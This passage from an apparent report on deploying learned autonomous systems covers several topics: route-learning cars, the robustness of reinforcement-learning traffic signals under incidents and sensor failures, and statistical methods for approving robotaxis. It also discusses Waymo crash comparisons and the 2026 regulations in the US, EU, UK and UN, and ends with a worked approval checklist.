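Even the selfish cars slightly reduced total travel time, so the claim that route learning harms traffic needs qualifying. The harm in this experiment was mainly to human drivers, who lost time while the learning cars gained it. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 helped human drivers by only another 0.1 percentage points and slowed both the learning cars and the traffic as a whole.

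The learning cars in the earlier Ingolstadt tests were slower than human drivers. The newer cars used a different algorithm, trained for longer and received estimates of each route's travel time. The results don't establish which change mattered most. The newer paper also treats simulated human drivers as plausible enough for training before deployment, which softens the group's original objection.

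An operator might still have little reason to adopt the social reward. When the researchers gave it only to the 10% of learning cars with the greatest influence on traffic, those cars' trips became 0.2% longer, while the selfish cars' trips became 4.2% shorter. If only one company adopted the reward, it could therefore be shortening its competitors' trips rather than its own.

All of these studies kept the roads and the daily demand for trips unchanged, so none of them tested an unexpected road closure. A closure could be worse for a fleet than for the same number of human drivers, because 400 cars that receive the same information and follow the same fixed policy may all choose the same detour, while human drivers would probably spread out more.

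### Traffic lights and blocked lanes

Research on traffic lights provides better evidence about unexpected events, because researchers have blocked lanes and disabled sensors in simulation. In these systems, each junction is an agent that chooses which traffic gets a green light. A bad choice at one junction can cause a queue that stretches back into the next.

*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) tested four learning methods on five road networks. In the difficult version, two incidents blocked lanes at random places during each simulated hour. Drivers slowed down near the incidents, changed lanes or looked for another route. The table gives average travel times in seconds for three of the networks, first without incidents and then with them.

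| Control method | Artificial grid, 16 junctions | Cologne, 3 junctions | Ingolstadt, 21 junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetable | 205 → 214 | 76 → 117 | 295 → 309 |
| Green for the most approaching vehicles | 145 → 161 | 135 → 158 | 302 → 334 |
| Each junction learns separately | 146 → 192 | 92 → 150 | 243 → 263 |
| Junctions learn under regional managers | 216 → 234 | 88 → 127 | 253 → 282 |

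Learning was clearly worthwhile in Ingolstadt, even with blocked lanes. On the grid, the simple rule worked better during incidents, and in Cologne the fixed timetable was best throughout. The figures for the learning methods come from their best stretches of training, so they probably overstate how well these methods perform.

The researchers then stopped the learning and tested the finished policies. In many cases, policies trained without incidents handled them better than policies trained with them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the policies trained with incidents had fitted too closely to the particular incidents in their training. The junctions that learned separately had trained for only 100 simulated hours, so they had encountered about 200 incidents. Training on a few examples of a rare event may therefore be worse than training on none, although a larger and more varied set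 might help.

Letting the system keep learning after deployment didn't reliably solve the problem either. When incidents began on the grid, average travel time with separate learners jumped from about 150 seconds to nearly 400, then fell gradually but remained unstable. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that current methods aren't yet reliable enough to use on real streets.

### Failed sensors and unusual demand

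Sensor failures are common enough that a traffic-light system has to be designed for them. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway detectors in which a quarter produced no data and the others were missing 29% of their measurements on average.

In their own simulations of ten road networks, each lane's detector had a set chance, from 5% to 70%, of reporting zero vehicles for a whole hour. Travel times under the learned controllers generally rose, but the typical increase was smaller than with noisy readings or detectors that covered only a short stretch of road. Failed detectors do not affect a fixed timetable, which uses no sensors.

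Al Rafi and colleagues also tested methods meant to make controllers more robust to faulty observations, including training with randomly corrupted sensors. When detectors failed, even the best method often left travel times longer than doing nothing. Across the problems they studied, the methods that worked best usually estimated what had changed, such as the true number of vehicles behind a noisy reading. Training a controller to be insensitive to the change tended to work less well.

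The detectors in this experiment fail independently, which may make the test too easy. Suppose a junction has eight detectors, each out of service a quarter of the time. If they fail independently, all eight are out together for about one hour in 65,000. If the failures all come from a shared cable, all eight are out a quarter of the time. A second source of information can help if it doesn't depend on the same equipment. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) found that a controller combining road detectors with data from connected vehicles was much less sensitive to missed vehicles than one using detectors alone.

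Training on varied trip patterns has worked better for unusual demand. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), a learned controller cut delays by 11% to 31% compared with a well-tuned conventional system. A controller trained on one pattern of trips did worse when the pattern changed substantially, but one trained on several still beat the conventional system on very different patterns. The experiment covered a single junction, so it didn't test whether neighbouring junctions would stay coordinated.

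### What a failure costs, and who can step in

The value of a fallback depends on what the machine is doing when it fails.

| System | Likely result of a bad decision | Safe stop | Human takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | a collision within seconds, or a blocked road | often possible, but the stopped car may be in the way | remote help, or staff who travel to the car |
| Traffic lights | longer queues, if a separate safeguard prevents conflicting greens | a fixed timetable | engineers, or police officers at the junction |
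| Power grid | overloaded lines, and a blackout if the overload spreads | none for the whole grid, though operators can disconnect some customers | control-room staff, if they have enough time |
| Drone team | a falling drone or an unfinished task | landing, if the ground below is clear | a pilot, who can't fly many drones at once |
| Warehouse robots | blocked aisles or damaged goods | stopping in place, in an area closed to people | staff, once the robots have stopped |

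Teams of drones or warehouse robots can also have trouble when one member drops out. Even if the remaining robots have no faults, they may have learned to divide the work in a way that depends on the missing one.

Driving is harder than controlling traffic lights mainly because a car has no equivalent of the fixed timetable. A junction can run on a timetable for days without sensors, with delay as the main drawback, but a car that loses its sensors can't safely continue for even a few seconds. A driving policy also typically makes several decisions every second, while the learned signal controllers in *Sim2Signal* make one every ten seconds.

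Driving is easier in other respects. A company can take one car off the road and leave the rest running, but a city can't remove a junction. One stopped car usually delays only the traffic around it. A car can also brake without waiting for other cars to decide, whereas power plants and customers on the same grid affect one another almost immediately.

Much of that advantage disappears when a whole fleet stops at once. Ordering 1,000 cars to stop immediately could prevent collisions, but it could also block hundreds of streets, including those that ambulances need. A fleet therefore needs a shutdown plan that sends cars to different places and gives them enough time to get there. If a fault makes even that drive unsafe, the company has to either stop the cars where they are and block streets, or let them keep driving despite the fault.

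## Deciding whether the evidence is good enough to deploy

Before a company puts new software into hundreds of cars, someone (such as its safety board or a regulator) has to decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. They can check how the car handles a list of situations, but no list includes every situation the car could meet.

An approver can put an upper limit on how often the car fails for any reason, and estimate how often new kinds of events will turn up, even though nobody can calculate the probability of an event that nobody has thought of.

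### Zero failures and the rule of three

Suppose a car completes n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the true collision rate could still be as high as 0.3% after 1,000 trials without a collision.

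The bound covers failures from every cause present in the trials, including causes nobody listed, but it is much weaker for any particular rare situation. A car that has driven a million miles without a failure probably fails fewer than three times per million miles. If it encountered only 20 traffic officers in those miles and obeyed them all, it might still disobey one officer in seven.

A log of unusual events helps to estimate how likely a new kind of event is. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next event will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. If a log of 2,000 events includes 30 kinds that occurred once, that chance is about 1.5%.

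The estimate depends on how finely engineers sort the events, and a car that misreads a situation may not log it as unusual. The estimate also doesn't measure how dangerous new events will be. To judge that, the approver can look at how the car handled those 30 events, each of which was new at the time.

### RAND's 275 million miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to road deaths for the research institute RAND. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the reliability R, the chance of getting through one mile without a death, was 0.9999999891. With a confidence level C of 95%, the number of miles needed is

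n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million.

A hundred cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would need to drive for about 12.5 years without a single death. The same statistics also give the distances required for a fleet that does have deaths.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
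| 2 | 578 million |

Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20% with 95% confidence, researchers would need to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot establish safety before deployment.

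Their arithmetic still holds, but fleets have grown. At four million miles a week, Waymo's cars cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. But they drive those miles after deployment, so the miles couldn't have justified the original decision to deploy.

The calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini making this point about RAND's argument. A software update or a move to a new city makes that assumption false.

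### Waymo's crash record

Injuries are common enough to measure much sooner than deaths. Waymo compared its 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 with human driving in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

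The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Waymo's researchers gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. They counted Waymo's crashes regardless of who was at fault.

They also raised the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The airbag comparison gives 82% without any such adjustment.

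The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that such comparisons are limited because Waymo's cars often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. This can't explain most of the difference, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, according to the company.

Peer-reviewed papers have applied the method to 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles, and Waymo publishes the data for others to check. The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS researchers read the crash reports and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury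 crashes.

IIHS found that Waymo had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo's own analysis found 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies counted different crashes over different periods, so both San Francisco figures could be right, but an approver shouldn't rely on either as a precise estimate for that city. IIHS's analysis was independent, but it had to use crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied.

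Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been considerably safer than the average human driver on city streets.

### What the average leaves out

A crash rate leaves out mistakes that don't cause a crash. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus, enters a closed lane or delays an ambulance adds nothing to Waymo's crash totals unless a collision follows. Some of these mistakes could have killed someone in slightly different circumstances.

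The comparison also excludes freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. None of the five areas gets heavy snow, so the comparison can't establish how the cars would do in it. The human injury rate also varies among those areas, from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so a result from one city may not hold in another.

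Updated software is even harder to judge. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because separating them would leave too few crashes for reliable statistics. If one release drove 10 million of the 271 million miles and had three times the usual rate of injury crashes, the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to about 81%.

Looking at crashes from the latest release alone doesn't help much at first. In a week of four million miles, Waymo would expect about 2.7 injury crashes at its usual rate. A release that doubled the rate would raise that to 5.4, but a week with five or more happens about 14% of the time even when the rate hasn't changed.

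### Why simulated kilometres don't simply add up

Simulation could supply the missing miles cheaply. Gigaflow's policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in training, more than three times RAND's figure. But those kilometres can't go into the rule of three alongside real ones. The car's failure rate per mile on the road is

Σ fₛ · pₛ + u,

where fₛ is how often listed situation s occurs per mile, pₛ is the chance that the car fails in it, and u is the rate of failures in situations nobody listed. Simulation can estimate pₛ, if the simulator is accurate. Only real driving can establish fₛ, and simulated driving provides no information about u, because a simulator contains only what someone put in it. After a million failure-free miles on the road, u could still be three per million miles, however many billions of kilometres the simulator adds.

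Simulation is most useful together with road data. Suppose engineers find from road data that a car encounters an officer overruling a traffic light once every 50,000 miles, and the car disobeys the officer in 2% of simulated cases. A fleet driving four million miles a week would then disobey an officer about 1.6 times a week. The engineers could estimate that 2% in an afternoon of simulation, but would need years of supervised driving to measure it on the road.

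They also have to show that the simulator is accurate, for example by recreating scenes from a test track and comparing the results. UN News reports that the UN's new rules require virtual testing tools to meet strict credibility criteria.

### Safety cases and unknown hazards

Since neither miles driven nor simulation can settle the question, regulators increasingly require a safety case, which Sidley describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The developer breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that evidence can support or refute. For instance, "the car obeys officers who overrule traffic signals" depends on claims that it recognises the officer's gestures, remembers an instruction when a lorry hides the officer, and waits somewhere harmless if it can't interpret the gestures.

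ISO 21448, the international standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate. These include most of the failures in unfamiliar situations. Developers sort situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They reduce the risk from known hazards through design and testing, and search for unknown ones through varied road driving, randomised simulation and reports from cars in use. The standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, not proof that no unknown hazards remain.

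UL 4600, an American standard whose main author was Koopman, specifies what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle must address. It sets no maximum acceptable crash rate, but it requires the developer to keep measuring after deployment whether the safety case's claims hold. If the safety case assumes that cars miss an officer's signal no more than once in 1,000 encounters, the developer has to count the encounters and the misses.

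A learned policy has no written rule for responding to officers that a reviewer could read. The developer therefore has to explain what the training data covered, test the policy on separate data, analyse its errors and reconsider the argument for deployment after retraining. If the policy learned by self-play, the reviewer should also look for cross-play results and tests with realistic human behaviour.

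A safety case can omit an important line of argument. Waymo says it evaluates every release candidate before deployment, but its August 2025 release still contained the school-bus fault.

### The rules in December 2026

California adopted the most detailed American rules in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that a company must prepare a safety case and test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash shows only that the rate is below 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. The mileage requirement can identify a car that drives badly, but most of the evidence that a car is safe must come from the safety case.

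California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires this case to cover the safety of the intended function and of the artificial intelligence. The company must also describe what the car does outside its operational design domain and when its connection to remote staff fails. Those staff must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds. If officials close an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

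Companies need new approval to add a type of road or a geographic area, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 mph. A software update alone isn't on that list, even if it replaces the entire driving policy. This is a serious gap for learned systems, although the DMV can immediately restrict a fleet if it finds an imminent hazard, as it did with Waymo's freeway service.

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) adds that remote workers need training and a valid driving licence, which may be foreign. Police can now issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the notice carries no set penalty.

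The federal government doesn't approve driverless systems before deployment. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet the safety standards, and NHTSA investigates defects afterwards. It relies partly on a standing order that requires crash reports, described in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Companies have five days to report a crash that involves a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment, a tow, or a struck pedestrian or cyclist. They report many lesser crashes monthly. NHTSA declined to add near misses because it would mean extra work for companies.

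California and NHTSA therefore miss some of the events most informative about unfamiliar situations. For the last three events in this table, we assume that nobody crashes.

| Event | Report to California | Report under the federal order |
|---|---|---|
| The car hits a pedestrian | yes | yes, within five days |
| It blocks a lane until staff drive it away | yes | no |
| It blocks a lane for four minutes, then drives on | no | no |
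| It passes a stopped school bus | only if an officer issues a notice | no |

Under California's new definition, fewer than 64 of Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco blackout would count as immobilisations, because the cars started driving again by themselves after the other stops.

Federal rules may soon cover how driverless cars behave on the road. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that regulators are working on such requirements. NHTSA also plans to make the crash-reporting order a permanent regulation.

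In the EU, Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. It suggests a target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing that a vehicle meets this target through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. The manufacturer must show how the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition and must report serious incidents after approval. A remote worker may assist the vehicle but not drive it.

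Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to meet the standard of a careful and competent human driver. It provides for licensed operators to be responsible for cars with nobody in charge on board, and for inspectors to investigate incidents. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and to allow passenger services earlier under separate permits.

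The UN's rules can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The version meant for worldwide use requires a safety case, tests (in simulation, on tracks and on roads) and monitoring after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Draft guidance covers the occurrences manufacturers must report.

### Whether safer on average is safe enough

If driverless cars crash less than people do, delaying them leads to more deaths and injuries. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. By Waymo's figures, a fleet driving four million miles a week has about 12 fewer injury crashes a week than human drivers would have over the same distance. A three-month halt would therefore mean about 160 more injury crashes.

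Smart Cities Dive quotes Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, as saying that data from millions of miles should count for more than "a single viral video".

Koopman argues that a good average doesn't excuse a mishandled emergency. An average can hide a risk to particular people, such as children leaving a school bus. We also don't let a clean record excuse a human driver who passes that bus. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman says that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large company, and that what matters is what the fine leads to.

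Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that human driving is far too dangerous to be the standard. The US Department of Transportation is closer to Koopman's position on emergencies. It considers a driverless car that can't deal safely with emergency crews a danger to the public, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

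The argument about delay is strong against halting a whole service, but much weaker against making a company fix a known fault or stay off one type of road. California's freeway ban left Waymo's city service running, which preserved the benefit measured in the crash data. But a regulator that demanded proof of good behaviour in every conceivable emergency would never approve any car, and no human driver could meet that standard either. Koopman's demand for a reasonable response to foreseeable emergencies is more practical, and a regulator can test for it.

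### A worked checklist

Suppose a company has run robotaxis in one city for 20 million miles. It wants to operate on both streets and freeways in a second city, starting with 50 cars and a newly trained policy. The new policy has driven 300,000 miles on the second city's streets with safety drivers. Human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles in each city. All these numbers are invented.

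| Question | Evidence | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Has the existing service been safer than human drivers? | 14 injury crashes in 20 million miles, against 60 expected | yes, with the old policy in the old city |
| Is the new policy safer in the new city? | no injury crashes in 300,000 miles | not shown; the rate could be 10 per million |
| Does it obey officers? | 300 runs of each staged version; 12 failures when a lorry hides the officer, none otherwise | fix before launch |
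| How many events will be of a new kind? | 2,000 unusual events logged, 30 of them the only one of their kind | about 1.5% |
| How does it handle them? | safety drivers had to step in during 3 of those 30 | allow only at low speeds |
| Can remote staff cope with a surge? | five workers, 30 seconds per answer | no; if all 50 cars ask at once, the last waits five minutes |
| Can emergency crews reach the company? | in a drill, staff answered in 20 seconds and redirected the fleet in 90 | yes |
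| Can the company reverse a bad update? | it can restore the old policy within an hour | only in the old city, where that policy has a record |

The officer test shows why the size of the fleet matters. Suppose a car meets an officer at a junction every 50,000 miles, and another vehicle hides the officer one time in ten. If the cars fail in 4% of those hidden cases, a fleet of 50 cars driving a total of 50,000 miles a week would make one mistake in about five years. A fleet driving four million miles a week would make the same mistake about every three weeks. The company already knows about the fault, so it should fix it while the fleet is small.

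New kinds of events are a more immediate concern. At the logged rate, the 50 cars would meet about five a week and mishandle one every two weeks. Because there are only 30 examples, the true share of mishandled events could be as high as 24%, or more than one a week. The approver should therefore limit the cars to slower streets, where a mistake is less likely to be fatal, and not approve them for the freeway, where the new policy has no record. The company also needs 13 remote workers to keep the longest wait in a surge to two minutes, unless it changes the software so that fewer cars request help.

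With those conditions, the approver could reasonably allow the launch and set a review date. After 20 weeks and a million miles without an injury crash, the upper bound would fall to the human rate of three per million miles. But even if the new policy is as good as the old one, it has about an even chance of at least one injury crash in that time. With one crash, the fleet would need about 1.6 million miles in total, or 32 weeks, to reach the same bound. The approver should agree on both targets with the company before the first trip.
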